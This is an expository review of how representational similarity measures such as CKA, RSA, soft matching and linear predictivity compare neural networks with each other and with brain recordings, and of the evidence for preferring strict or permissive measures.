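Khosla and Williams think rotation-invariant measures wrongly ignore the tuning of single units. The usual defense of these measures is that the next layer multiplies the responses by a matrix of weights. Rotating the weights can compensate for any rotation of the responses, so the choice of axes seems not to matter.

Khosla and Williams reply that this leaves out the nonlinearity. Many networks apply a function such as ReLU to each unit separately. ReLU keeps positive responses and replaces negative ones with zero. Because it acts along the axes of the response space, rotating the responses first can change its output.

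The toy network's two units respond to input b with (−1, 0) and to input d with (0, −1). ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so no later layer can distinguish b from d. In the version rotated by 45°, the responses are (−0.71, 0.71) to b and (−0.71, −0.71) to d. ReLU turns these into (0, 0.71) and (0, 0), which a later layer can distinguish. CKA scores the two networks as identical before the ReLU, even though only the rotated one has different responses to b and d after it.

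Khosla and Williams give an example from the first layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Many of its 64 filters detect edges, but little sign of edge detectors remained after a random rotation of the filters. Rotation-invariant measures would not detect this change.

### The rotation test

Special axes would not be much use for comparing networks if every network had different ones. Khosla and Williams therefore tested whether separately trained networks end up with similar axes. They took the tables of two networks and gradually applied a random rotation to one table, measuring soft matching at each stage. If the axes were arbitrary, soft matching should stay about the same, because the original axes would be no better than any others. If the networks had converged on similar units, soft matching should fall as the rotation grows.

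The match between networks fell when their original axes were changed. This held in early and late layers, for convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for networks with different architectures, and for networks trained on different sets of images. The match on the original axes was far from perfect, but it was better than chance.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the work to brains. They found consistent axes, which they call privileged, across people, across artificial networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense, such as vision. They also report that these axes have practical advantages: fewer neurons need to be active, later stages need less wiring, and generalization improves under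 biologically realistic constraints. If that is right, a rotated copy of a brain area would lack these advantages.

The effect is weaker in language models. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six families. The units are coordinates of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a model reads and adds to. For each unit of a target, the researchers used one set of sentences to pick the model unit that correlated best with it, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. This matching favors wide networks, but rotation doesn't change a network's width, so the comparison between original and rotated axes is still fair.

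When the target was another language model, the average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The drop was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. When the targets were brain scans of people reading sentences, rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, again for every model.

De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that best matched the target. This rotation matched much better than the original axes, especially when the target was another model or a linguistic feature, so most of what two language models share does not line up with their individual units. In sensory areas of the brain and in convolutional networks, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation. A measure that ignores rotation therefore seems to miss more in vision than in language, and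 a researcher who wants one language model to share another's structure has less reason to require their units to match.

It isn't clear why language models have privileged axes. When de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in their random seed, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end, so most of it is learned. But the residual stream has no ReLU or similar function acting on each coordinate, and the theorem in *Contravariance Theory* doesn't predict privileged axes there. That theorem derives unit-level agreement from agreement under linear maps. One possible cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the original axes differently from rotated ones.

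A low unit-level score can also be misleading. Networks can represent more features than they have units by spreading each feature over several units, which researchers call superposition. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that two networks may arrange the same features differently across their units. They could then share every feature and still score poorly on soft matching.

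### Telling families of networks apart

A stricter measure should also be better at telling systems apart. Khosla and Williams tested this on the puzzle about visual streams, using brain scans of four people who each saw 1,000 photographs three times. They compared the scans with two convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a hybrid of the two. Linear predictivity ranked the networks similarly in all three streams. Soft matching gave higher scores in the ventral stream than in the other two, and within the ventral stream it gave convolutional networks higher scores than transformers.

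Marvi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, using a different measure that is sensitive to tuning. Standard vision networks matched the ventral stream better than the other two visual streams, and the difference was clearer with the new measure than with comparisons of population geometry.

These results fit what neuroscientists already believed about the streams, and Khosla and Williams count that in soft matching's favor. The support is modest because researchers use the measures partly to test whether those beliefs are right.

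Wu and colleagues tried to make the test more objective by using groups known in advance. They took 35 vision networks trained on the same collection of photographs and sorted them into six families by architecture and by whether training used labels. They then asked whether each measure gave higher scores to pairs from the same family than to pairs from different families. Their main statistic, d′, is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

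d′ = (mean within families − mean between families) / √((variance within + variance between) / 2)

If same-family pairs average 0.8, cross-family pairs average 0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1, then d′ is 3. Averaged over pairs of families, the seven measures came out as follows:

| Measure | What it fits | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Nothing | 3.95 |
| CKA | Nothing | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | A pairing of units | 3.59 |
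| Procrustes | A rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | A linear map | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | Linear maps of both tables | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Linear maps of both tables | 1.02 |

SVCCA and PWCCA are variants of CCA. SVCCA discards the directions with the least variance before applying CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight to the directions that account for more of the representation.

Among the measures that fit a map, separation falls as the map becomes more flexible, which is consistent with the argument for strictness. But RSA and CKA separate better than soft matching, even though they ignore rotations and soft matching is sensitive to them.

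The scoring method may explain this. Wu and colleagues scored soft matching, Procrustes and linear predictivity by averaging correlations between matched units, which ignore each unit's scale. So although RSA and CKA are more permissive than soft matching about rotations, they are stricter about how much each unit varies. If families of networks differ in how they spread variance, RSA and CKA would detect it. If this explanation is right, the results still favor strictness, but they don't show that matching single units is the most useful kind.

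The choice of statistic matters too. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) also reports how often a same-family pair outscores a cross-family pair. The rate was 0.926 for RSA, 0.899 for soft matching, 0.898 for Procrustes and 0.814 for linear predictivity, where chance is 0.5. By this standard, soft matching has almost no advantage over Procrustes, and the only large gap is between linear predictivity and the other three.

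Wu and colleagues ran a parallel test on brains, using scans of four people looking at 1,000 photographs. They compared ten visual regions, on the premise that the same region in two people should score higher on a good similarity measure than two different regions. They left out comparisons within one person, because scans blur neighboring regions together and make them look alike. They also dropped the two CCA variants, whose scores were inflated because the scans had many voxels relative to the number of images. The pattern was much the same as for the networks, and the more permissive maps separated the regions less well. This is probably the better test, since there are independent anatomical and functional grounds for separating brain regions.

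It is less obvious that families of artificial networks should look different. Wu and colleagues concede in *Measuring the Measures* that the standard rests on human intuition, and that networks from different families may sometimes converge on similar representations. If they do, a measure that separates them emphasizes a difference that may not matter, and linear predictivity's low d′ could correctly reflect that the families hold much the same information.

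Wu and colleagues' own results give some reason to take this seriously. They combined all seven measures into a single similarity score, using a method that strengthens links supported by several measures. The combined score separated the families far better than any single measure, with a d′ of 12.42. But when they clustered the networks by this score without reference to the families, the self-supervised networks (those trained without labels) formed one cluster, convolutional networks and transformers alike. So a self-supervised convolutional network looked more like a self-supervised transformer than like a convolutional network trained with labels. Part of the high d′ may also come from the method, since strengthening links between near neighbors tends to sharpen any existing clusters.

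A measure can also achieve high separation by detecting a trivial difference between networks. The last layer of a standard ResNet, a common convolutional design, has no negative responses before the classifier, while a vision transformer's usually does. A score based only on whether negative numbers are present would separate the two perfectly without comparing how they represent a single image. Klabunde and colleagues reviewed another test of discrimination, in which similarity scores were used to match corresponding layers in networks differing only in their random seed, and found that no measure consistently came out ahead.

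### Recovering a model known to be right

Model recovery tests a comparison procedure without requiring agreement on which networks should look alike. Researchers generate data from a known model, compare the data with several candidates that include the true model, and check whether the true model scores best. If it often doesn't, the procedure can't be trusted to pick the best model of a brain.

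Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, did this with six vision networks of different designs. They treated one network at a time as the brain and compared its responses to 3,200 images of synthetic objects with those of candidate networks. The candidates included one of the same design, usually trained from different starting weights. Under linear regression, the right design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one did for several. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best predictor was CORnet-S, which has them. A neuroscientist with only those scores would have wrongly concluded that the system had feedback loops.

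In tests by Han and colleagues, CKA ranked the right design first for every target, which fits the case for strictness. But it lost this advantage when they left the true design out of the candidates and asked more broadly whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer. Across 26 candidate networks and three targets, the scores showed no significant difference between the two classes at 15 layers for CKA and 10 for regression. The stricter measure did slightly worse in this test, which is closer to brain research because no candidate there is exactly right either.

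Han and colleagues used noiseless responses, which no experiment on people can provide. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) simulated more realistic data based on human judgments. In the experiment they imitated, people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. To predict the choices, a researcher multiplies a network's responses by a fitted table of weights and takes the inner product for each pair of photographs. The pair with the largest inner product is the most similar, so the third photograph is the most likely choice.

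Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human choices in this way. They adjusted each one so that its simulated choices were as variable as people's, then used it to generate artificial data. All 20 networks, including the one that had produced the data, were then fitted from scratch and compared on how well they predicted choices about new images.

The true network scored highest less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the scores carry information, but the errors were not random. A version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, repeatedly scored highest on data that other networks had generated. Reducing every network to 500 principal components, so that all had the same number of weights to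 fit, did not help.

A network can predict its own data less well than a rival does, even though relearning the original weights would let it predict them perfectly. This is because the fitting estimates the weights from noisy choices and penalizes weights that change the representation a lot. Avitan and Golan found that networks were harder to recover when fitting them to people had moved their representations further from where they started. A plausible explanation is that the generated data then resemble human judgments more than they resemble the network's own untransformed representation. A rival that began closer to human judgments needs less adjustment and can predict the data better.

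Avitan and Golan compared a full table of weights with a narrower table, a single weight per unit, and no fitting at all. The true network was generally easier to identify when the fit was less flexible, but the networks then predicted real human choices less well. With the full table, several networks came close to the best accuracy possible given how much people disagree, and none was significantly better than all the others.

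These simulations used human choices, and Avitan and Golan say that the trade-off could be milder or more severe for brain recordings. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a related result from a simulated zebrafish whose circuit the researchers knew. An automated search found models that were highly accurate on ordinary test data but failed on unfamiliar stimuli, and giving the search information about the circuit's structure helped it recover the mechanism. This information constrains the model instead of the similarity measure, but in both cases flexibility let the wrong candidate fit well.

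### Scores that no one trained on

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that were not trained to raise the similarity score being studied. One exception is *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, which used soft matching to train networks toward or away from a reference network's axes. The other studies show which measures can distinguish between networks produced by ordinary training, but not which measures make good training targets.

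CKA, for example, did well in both the family test and Han and colleagues' recovery test. If families of networks differ mainly in the directions with the most variance, CKA's emphasis on those directions helps to tell the families apart. But a network in training could raise its CKA by copying only those few directions of the target. Experiments that optimize the scores directly could show whether networks do this.

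## The case for permissive measures

A strict measure can mislead too, by lowering a network's score for differences that don't affect what the network does. Defenders of permissive measures, mainly linear predictivity, think this happens often. Some also doubt that strictness adds much, because for networks trained on hard tasks, a good linear match may already imply that single units match.

### What the next layer can undo

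The next layer's weights can compensate for any invertible linear map of the responses, not only for a rotation. If the responses X become XM and the weights W become M⁻¹W, nothing changes downstream:

(XM)(M⁻¹W) = XW

The network's output stays the same for every input, including those outside the probe set. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) credits Raghu and colleagues with the argument that a similarity measure should therefore ignore M.

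*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) applied an invertible map to the hidden layer of a small digit-recognition network and compensated for it in the final classifier. The network's predictions stayed identical up to numerical precision, but the cosine similarities between its hidden-layer responses to pairs of images changed, some of them substantially.

Neuroscientists make a similar argument. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out that if a linear decoder can recover something from a brain area, a single neuron with enough connections to that area could too. Neuroscientists sometimes call such information "explicit". An invertible linear map leaves all of it explicit, so if two areas differ only by such a map, the neurons that read from them have access to the same information.

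Some differences between networks may also come from the training procedure rather than the task. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) analyzed a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its input and then reconstructs it through a linear output layer. That layer can undo any invertible map, so many different representations allow equally good reconstructions. Shi and colleagues proved that the training procedure determines which of these maps the network learns, and therefore whether two training runs agree on the distances between inputs. Their theory is less reliable for ordinary networks, where experiments contradicted several of its predictions.

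One gap in the readout argument is that it treats all readout weights as equally available, however large. Suppose a brain area's responses shrink a thousandfold along one direction. A downstream neuron can compensate with weights a thousand times larger, but these also magnify any noise added after the shrinking. The information is still in the table of average responses, but the neuron may not be able to recover it in practice.

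A researcher interested only in decoding could also reasonably choose a stricter measure than linear predictivity. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) showed in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA and CCA both measure how well the best linear readouts of two systems agree, averaged over many decoding tasks. Procrustes distance sets an upper limit on how far apart those readouts can be.

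Another objection, which Klabunde and colleagues include in their survey, is that an invertible map can change how a network learns without changing its output. Suppose a unit's response triples and its outgoing weight falls to a third of its value. The gradient for that weight is now three times as large, and each change in the weight moves the output three times as far. One step of gradient descent on this weight therefore changes the output nine times as much as before, so the original and rescaled networks would diverge with further training even though they start with the same output for every input.

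Finally, Khosla and Williams raise an objection about ReLU. The next layer can undo any invertible map applied after the ReLU, but usually not one applied before it.

### As close as two brains

Researchers can also choose a measure by asking how strictly the brains of two members of the same species match. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that the number of neurons in the human neocortex can vary by up to a factor of two between people. If a measure requires each unit to have a counterpart, even a perfect copy of one person's visual cortex could score badly against another person's.

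Thobani and colleagues therefore propose comparing animals with each other first. They define the Inter-Animal Transform Class as the smallest set of maps that predicts one animal's responses from another's, in the same brain area, as accurately as possible. Researchers would then use that set to compare a model with an animal. A model does well if the maps relate it to an animal as accurately as they relate one animal to another.

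Nobody can yet search through every possible set of maps, so Thobani and colleagues tested existing methods on two criteria. A good method should predict responses accurately between animals within an area, and it should also keep different areas apart. To combine the criteria, they used a silhouette score. For each table of responses, a is the average dissimilarity to tables from the same area in other animals, and b is the average dissimilarity to tables from other areas:

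silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score can favor a permissive measure. Suppose a strict measure gives a dissimilarity of 0.8 between the same area in two animals and 0.9 between different areas. Its silhouette is 0.11, because both dissimilarities are high. A more permissive measure that gives 0.3 and 0.6 for the same comparisons has a silhouette of 0.5.

The first population Thobani and colleagues tested consisted of copies of one vision network, trained from different random starting weights and with the data in different orders. Each unit applied softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, followed by noise like that of real neurons. In the middle layers, linear regression predicted one copy's responses from another's only moderately well. Before the softplus, though, the copies were close to linearly related at every layer. The softplus made their responses less linearly related,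 and the next layer's weights reversed this effect. They call this pattern zippering.

A better map, designed using this pattern, inverts the softplus, applies a fitted linear map, and then applies the softplus again. It predicted responses much better than linear regression did. A seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns did not do substantially better, which suggests that little accuracy was left to gain. That network was also worse than the new map at distinguishing layers. Soft matching had the lowest accuracy, and its silhouette was lower than the new map's because it gave such low similarity scores to copies of the same layer.

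Results from mice were similar. In recordings from 31 mice across six brain areas, soft matching again predicted responses worst, and an approximate version of the new map did better than linear regression. In brain scans of people viewing 1,000 photographs, ridge regression was best on both criteria. The new map was close behind in accuracy, perhaps because scans are too coarse to show the nonlinearity's effect.

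These results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who found that stricter maps separated brain regions better. The statistics may explain part of the disagreement. A measure can have a high d′ even if it rates the same region in two people as very different, as long as it consistently rates different regions as even more different. The silhouette penalizes large differences between people in the same region.

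Thobani and colleagues also argue for using linear predictivity in both directions between model and brain, since either animal can serve as the predictor when two animals are compared. Most studies only predict the brain from the model. But a model can contain everything in the brain area along with a great deal that isn't there, and predicting in one direction won't reveal this. When Thobani and colleagues revisited Khosla and Williams's comparison of convolutional networks and transformers, ridge regression in both directions separated the models more than soft matching did. So some of the weakness of linear predictivity comes from using it in only one direction.

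The animal standard depends on the recordings as well as the brains. An electrode array samples a small share of an area's neurons, so a neuron recorded in one mouse may have an exact but unrecorded counterpart in another. This would lower soft-matching scores even if the two brains matched neuron for neuron. Incomplete sampling can't explain the result for the artificial population, where the researchers could record every unit. Thobani and colleagues expect the true class to be stricter than their map, with limits on which units the linear step may mix.

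Feather and colleagues turn the same idea into a pass-or-fail test, the NeuroAI Turing Test. A researcher computes the distances between every pair of animals and the distances from the model to each animal, then compares the two sets statistically. The model passes if the sets don't differ significantly and the model-to-animal distances aren't systematically larger. Researchers can use any measure, but Feather and colleagues recommend the "sharpest" class of maps that suits the scientific question. Some benchmarks leave little room for improvement by this standard, since models of macaque inferotemporal cortex reach about 90% of the agreement between animals.

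A significance test is weak evidence of similarity when there are few animals. With three animals and a symmetric measure, the test compares three distances with three others. A two-sided rank-sum test then can't give a p-value below 0.1, so no model could fail at the usual threshold of 0.05, and whether a model passed would depend entirely on the second condition.

Whether a model appears to match the brain can also depend on the measure. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with scans of ten people watching short videos. The best models matched or beat the agreement between people in almost every region under linear predictivity, but not under RSA. Höfling and colleagues also measured how similar each region was to all the others. This pattern was very stable across people, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce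 it. A model can therefore appear to match a brain region under a permissive measure while having the wrong relations to other regions.

Agreement between animals suggests a limit on how closely a network should be trained to match any one of them. If two monkeys' neural responses score 0.6 against each other on some measure, training a network to improve from 0.6 to 0.8 against one monkey would probably teach it that monkey's peculiarities, or the noise in its recordings. A network trained to match single units risks copying more of these peculiarities than one trained to match only up to a linear map.

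### When a linear match implies a unit match

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi go further and argue that under certain conditions the choice of measure hardly matters. The name comes from Cao and Yamins's earlier idea that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. Two networks that solve a hard task may therefore be unable to differ much.

The argument uses two kinds of match, both defined on a layer's values before its ReLU or softplus. Two networks have weak alignment at a layer if a one-to-one linear map, plus a constant shift, turns one network's values exactly into the other's. Strong alignment requires individual units in the two networks to be equal with softplus, or nonzero multiples of each other with ReLU.

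The theorem counts only units that the task uses. A ReLU unit is "used" if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its zero boundary, at least part of that boundary is not shared with any other unit, and its outgoing weights are not all zero. If a unit is positive for every input, the ReLU never changes its value, so a linear layer could do the same job.

A two-unit example shows why ReLU forces a match. Let network A have values z₁ and z₂ before the ReLU, and let the next layer receive ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂). Network B has the same values rotated by 45°, so the two networks are weakly aligned at this layer. Suppose z₂ stays at 1 while z₁ rises from −0.5 to 0.5. A's first output stays at 0 until z₁ reaches 0 and then rises, so its graph has a kink. B's values, (1 + z₁)/√2 and (1 − z₁)/√2, are positive over the whole range, so the ReLU does not change them and both graphs are straight lines.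 No weighted sum of straight lines has a kink, so B cannot match A at the next layer.

Suppose the networks match linearly at both layers. Then every kink in A must appear in B at the same inputs. A has a kink where z₁ = 0, so some unit of B must also cross zero there. B's values are a linear function of A's, plus a shift, and two such functions that are zero along the same boundary must be multiples of each other, so that unit of B is z₁ times a constant. The constant can be negative, in which case soft matching would not count the two units as a match.

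Theorem 1 turns this into a lower bound on the share of A's units that have a counterpart in B:

share matched ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in A's layer, and m is the fewest units that a network of that architecture can use and still do the task as well as A. If m is at least 400 and the layer has 512 units, at least 78% of the units match. If the layer has 4,096 units, the guarantee drops to about 10%. Harder tasks strengthen the guarantee because they raise m.

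Real networks never match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also proved an approximate version. It subtracts from m/d a penalty that depends on the squared errors of the linear fits at the two layers. As the errors shrink to zero, every unit the task requires eventually has a partner. They did not calculate a constant in the penalty, so the theorem can't be used to determine how good a linear fit has to be in practice.

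Yamins and Nayebi work backward from the end of the network to explain why two networks should match linearly at both layers, which Theorem 1 doesn't explain. Suppose two networks match linearly at their last layer, as they roughly should if they have learned the same task. Each network's last layer is a weighted sum of ReLU or softplus terms from the layer before. If neither network has redundant units, such a sum can almost always be broken into its terms in only one way, so both networks must have the same terms, and their units match one layer earlier. A unit match is also a linear match, so the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn.

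This second result doesn't require a linear match at two adjacent layers, but it does require minimal networks, which have no redundant units. It also holds only "generically", meaning that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of all possible weights. Training doesn't sample weights at random from that space, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it might tend to produce the exceptions. Errors can also grow on the way back through the layers. If each step can double the mismatch, the squared mismatch can grow 1,024-fold over five layers.

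Transformers are a partial exception. Their hidden MLP units and attention heads can match across networks in the required way, but the coordinates of the residual stream need not. In an idealized transformer, rotating the whole stream and adjusting every weight matrix that reads from it or adds to it to compensate would leave the network's function unchanged. The task therefore doesn't favor any one set of coordinates, which fits the very small advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for the original axes. A strict measure applied to the residual stream could penalize a difference that has no effect on the output.

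It is unclear how closely trained networks meet the conditions. Yamins and Nayebi think m/d is often moderate or high, partly because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the models use their extra capacity. However, Yamins and Nayebi have not measured m/d, and the zippering results give some reason for doubt. If every unit had a counterpart, the copies of the vision network would have matched as well after the softplus as before it. They didn't, so at least some units had no counterpart, even though the copies shared an architecture and a task. No experiment seems to have tested the theorems directly.

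### Duplicated units and the core geometry

Even when the theorems hold, they don't guarantee a high score on RSA or CKA, because duplicated units can lower both. Suppose the toy network has ten copies of x1 instead of one, each with a tenth of the original outgoing weight. The output is the same, but CKA falls to 0.77 and RSA to 0.45.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how far such changes can go in networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a broad class of weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged all affect the hidden responses by adding, duplicating or rescaling units. Added units can have outgoing weights of zero, or several can cancel one another out.

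With enough spare units, these changes can produce almost any RSA score. Theiss and colleagues measured RSA by correlating Gram matrices. For P probe inputs in general position, each with at least P − 1 input values, a ReLU network can come arbitrarily close to a correlation of 1 or −1 with any target without changing the function it computes. This takes at most P(P − 1)/2 − 1 extra units, or 4,949 for 100 photographs.

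The Gram matrix of such a network splits into a part from features that the function needs and a part from features that have no effect on the output. Yamins and Nayebi propose a corrected RSA that compares only the necessary part, which they call the core. The researcher first merges duplicate units and removes units with no net effect. In the simpler version, the researcher then rescales each remaining unit's responses to length one, so that all units count equally. The ten copies of x1 count once, and the corrected score returns to 1. Yamins and Nayebi proved that two networks that meet their theorem's conditions always score 1 on this corrected RSA, and they derived similar results for CKA.

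The other version gives more weight to units that affect the output more. One form weights each unit by the size of its responses times the size of its outgoing weights. Tripling a unit's responses and cutting its outgoing weights to a third leaves this product unchanged, so the score no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

Both corrections are hard to apply to a brain because a table of recordings doesn't include the neurons' outgoing connections. Uneven sampling adds to the difficulty, because if an electrode array happens to record many similar neurons, the table looks as though the brain had duplicated them. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that this could explain some of the disagreement between RSA and linear predictivity on real data, but they leave the test to future work.

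Theiss and colleagues are less optimistic. They argue that contravariance need not hold for networks with spare capacity unless something else limits how the network implements its function. If networks grow along with their tasks, a harder task need not leave fewer implementations. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which assume that networks have no redundant units or count only the used ones, but it makes that assumption important.

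One possible limit is a preference for small weights. Theiss and colleagues showed that, under some further conditions, all versions of a network with the smallest total squared weights have the same Gram matrix, however wide the network is. Units with no effect on the output disappear because their incoming weights only add to the total. Weight decay, a standard penalty on squared weights, pushes training toward such a solution but doesn't guarantee reaching it.

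### Training on one layer

Under the assumptions of the contravariance theorems, a linear match brings a unit match with it. But those assumptions suggest that training on linear predictivity alone often won't produce a unit match, so strict training targets may still be needed. This is an inference from the assumptions, not a result that Yamins and Nayebi proved.

Suppose a researcher trains an image classifier so that one of its layers predicts recordings from 168 sites in a macaque's brain. Theorem 1 also requires a linear match at the next layer, which the loss does not encourage. The backward argument requires a match at the end of the network, but the classifier and the brain have no last layer in common. The recordings are also firing rates, which correspond to responses after the nonlinearity, while the theorems concern values before it.

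Spare capacity is a bigger problem. The classifier could devote 168 extra units to copying the recordings and give them outgoing weights of zero. Linear predictivity would then be perfect, even if the units that do the classifying hadn't changed. The theorem doesn't cover the extra units, because they aren't "used" in its sense. RSA has the same problem. Theiss and colleagues showed that a network can add another network's features in units whose effects on the output cancel out, then enlarge those features until they dominate the Gram matrix. The score approaches 1 even if the two networks compute entirely different functions.

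Weight decay would normally discourage such extra units, but with a similarity term in the loss, they lower the total loss whenever the penalty on their weights is smaller than λ times the gain in the similarity score.

Some training setups come closer to meeting the conditions. The target could be another network trained on the same hard task, and the loss could reward a linear match in both directions, measured before the nonlinearity at two adjacent layers. The trained network could also be narrow enough to need most of its units for the task. A permissive target might then produce matching units even though the loss doesn't require them.

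## Whether a high score can be reached without the target's structure

A classifier with spare units could score high on linear predictivity or RSA without changing how it classifies anything, but an optimizer might never find such a solution. Cloos and colleagues ran the most direct test of what an optimizer does find. They had an optimizer change a table of numbers to raise a similarity score, with no network or task involved.

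### Optimizing noise toward brain recordings

They started with a table of Gaussian random numbers, the same size as a table of monkey recordings. The training algorithm Adam then adjusted every entry to make the two tables more similar, and stopped once the score was close to 1. Along the way, the researchers fitted decoders to the synthetic table and tested them on held-out rows, to see whether the table had picked up what the recordings contain about the monkeys' tasks. They used recordings from five experiments:

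| Brain area | Rows × columns | What the decoders had to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 1,080 × 448 | Whether color or motion mattered |
| Frontal eye field | 462 × 278 | Whether color or motion mattered |
| Primary motor cortex | 3,910 × 141 | Which of eight directions the monkey reached in |
| Inferotemporal cortex | 3,200 × 168 | Which of eight kinds of object the image showed |
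| Early visual areas V1 and V2 | 270 × 205 | Whether the image showed a texture or noise |

In the first two experiments, monkeys watched a cloud of moving colored dots and had to report either the color or the motion, depending on a cue. The columns of the tables for these two experiments are principal components that together keep 99% of the variance.

On the frontal eye field recordings, CKA and unregularized linear predictivity both came close to 1 while the decoders still recovered the cue less well from the synthetic table than from the recordings. Cross-validation did not always prevent this. When the researchers optimized ridge regression scores on held-out experimental conditions, the score again approached 1 for some values of the penalty, even though the synthetic table contained less task information than the recordings.

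With unregularized regression, the score is near 0.6 before optimization begins, because 278 columns of random numbers can by chance reproduce about 60% of the variance in a table with 462 rows.

What counts as a good score depends on both the measure and the recordings. Cloos and colleagues found the score at which decoding accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its level in the recordings. For the prefrontal recordings, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across measures. With a measure based on angular Procrustes distance, it was about 0.5 for the prefrontal cortex but above 0.8 for the frontal eye field.

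Some of the optimized tables gave better decoding than the recordings. Cloos and colleagues suspected that optimization had removed noise, but deleting the low-variance components from the recordings did not produce the same improvement, and they left the effect unexplained. So even when a decoder works well on an optimized table, the table may not hold the information the way the brain does.

A free table is also easier to manipulate than a network. A network has to compute every response from its input with the same weights, and the task loss also affects those weights. The experiment therefore shows which tables would score highly, but a particular network may not be able to produce them.

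### Why low-variance structure goes missing

Cloos and colleagues also tracked how well the synthetic table captured each principal component of the target. It captured the components with the most variance first, and under CKA it captured those with less variance only when the score was already very high.

To see why, take a target whose principal components have variances v₁, v₂ and so on. Copy it exactly, except that random noise of the same variance replaces component k. With enough probe inputs, the noise is almost uncorrelated with everything in the target. The product XᵀY then has one singular value for each component, proportional to vᵢ for the components that survived and close to zero for the one that didn't. CKA adds up the squares of these singular values, while NBS adds up the values themselves:

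CKA ≈ 1 − vₖ² / Σ vᵢ²

NBS ≈ 1 − vₖ / Σ vᵢ

The angular Procrustes score rescales the angle θ whose cosine is NBS, so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle:

angular Procrustes score = 1 − 2θ/π

With three components of variance 10, 3 and 1, the scores are:

| Component replaced by noise | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 1 | 0.991 | 0.929 | 0.758 |
| Variance 3 | 0.918 | 0.786 | 0.575 |
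| Variance 10 | 0.091 | 0.286 | 0.184 |

Suppose the smallest component carries the cue. With the similarity weight λ at 1, restoring that component lowers the similarity term of the training loss by 0.009 under CKA, 0.071 under NBS and 0.242 under the angular Procrustes score. If restoring it also raised the task loss by 0.02, training would restore it under NBS or the angular Procrustes score but not under CKA.

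Part of this gap comes from the scale. NBS and the angular Procrustes score always rank tables in the same order, but the angle changes quickly near a perfect match, which magnifies small mismatches. Converting CKA to an angle in the same way lowers it from 0.991 to 0.914. The rest of the gap, from 0.914 to 0.758, comes from the squaring.

CKA's squaring of the variances matters most when a target has many weak components. If one component has variance 10 and a hundred others have variance 0.1 each, the weak ones together hold half the total variance. Replacing all hundred with noise leaves CKA at about 0.99, while NBS falls to about 0.5.

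A measure's invariance class doesn't alone determine how easily a network can score high without the target's structure, since CKA, NBS and the angular Procrustes score share a class but differ in this respect. Linear predictivity also shows this, because it ignores far more than CKA does, yet would give 13/14, or 0.929, in the first row of the table. A missing component lowers its score by that component's full share of the variance. A network can still get a regression score of 0.98 while missing anything that accounts for less than 2% of the variance.

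Cloos and colleagues checked the formulas on all five sets of recordings by replacing one component at a time, and the scores closely matched the predictions. When they swapped the recordings for random Gaussian tables with the same variances, the components appeared at nearly the same scores. A researcher could therefore use a target's variances to estimate, before training, which components would be missing at a given score.

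With regression, two networks can also reach the same score while missing different parts of the target. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, split the error of ridge regression across the principal components of the predicting network. They then summarized it with two numbers:

prediction error = R × √D

R measures the overall size of the errors, and D is roughly the number of components they are spread over. A prediction error of 0.3 could come from a single component (R = 0.3, D = 1) or from a hundred (R = 0.03, D = 100). Among 516 layers from 32 vision networks, many with similar prediction errors had quite different values of R and D.

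### Which scores guarantee others

A second score might reveal a missing component that the first doesn't. Cloos and colleagues tested this by optimizing a single table toward a chosen pair of scores, such as a high CKA and a low angular Procrustes score, and repeating this for a grid of pairs. The pairs they couldn't reach show which scores constrain each other.

For the frontal eye field recordings, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, and an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 guaranteed an unregularized regression score above 0.9. These guarantees make sense because an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 corresponds to an NBS of 0.988, so the two tables almost coincide after a rotation and rescaling. Neither guarantee held in reverse, and a regression score of 0.9 was compatible with a wide range of angular Procrustes scores.

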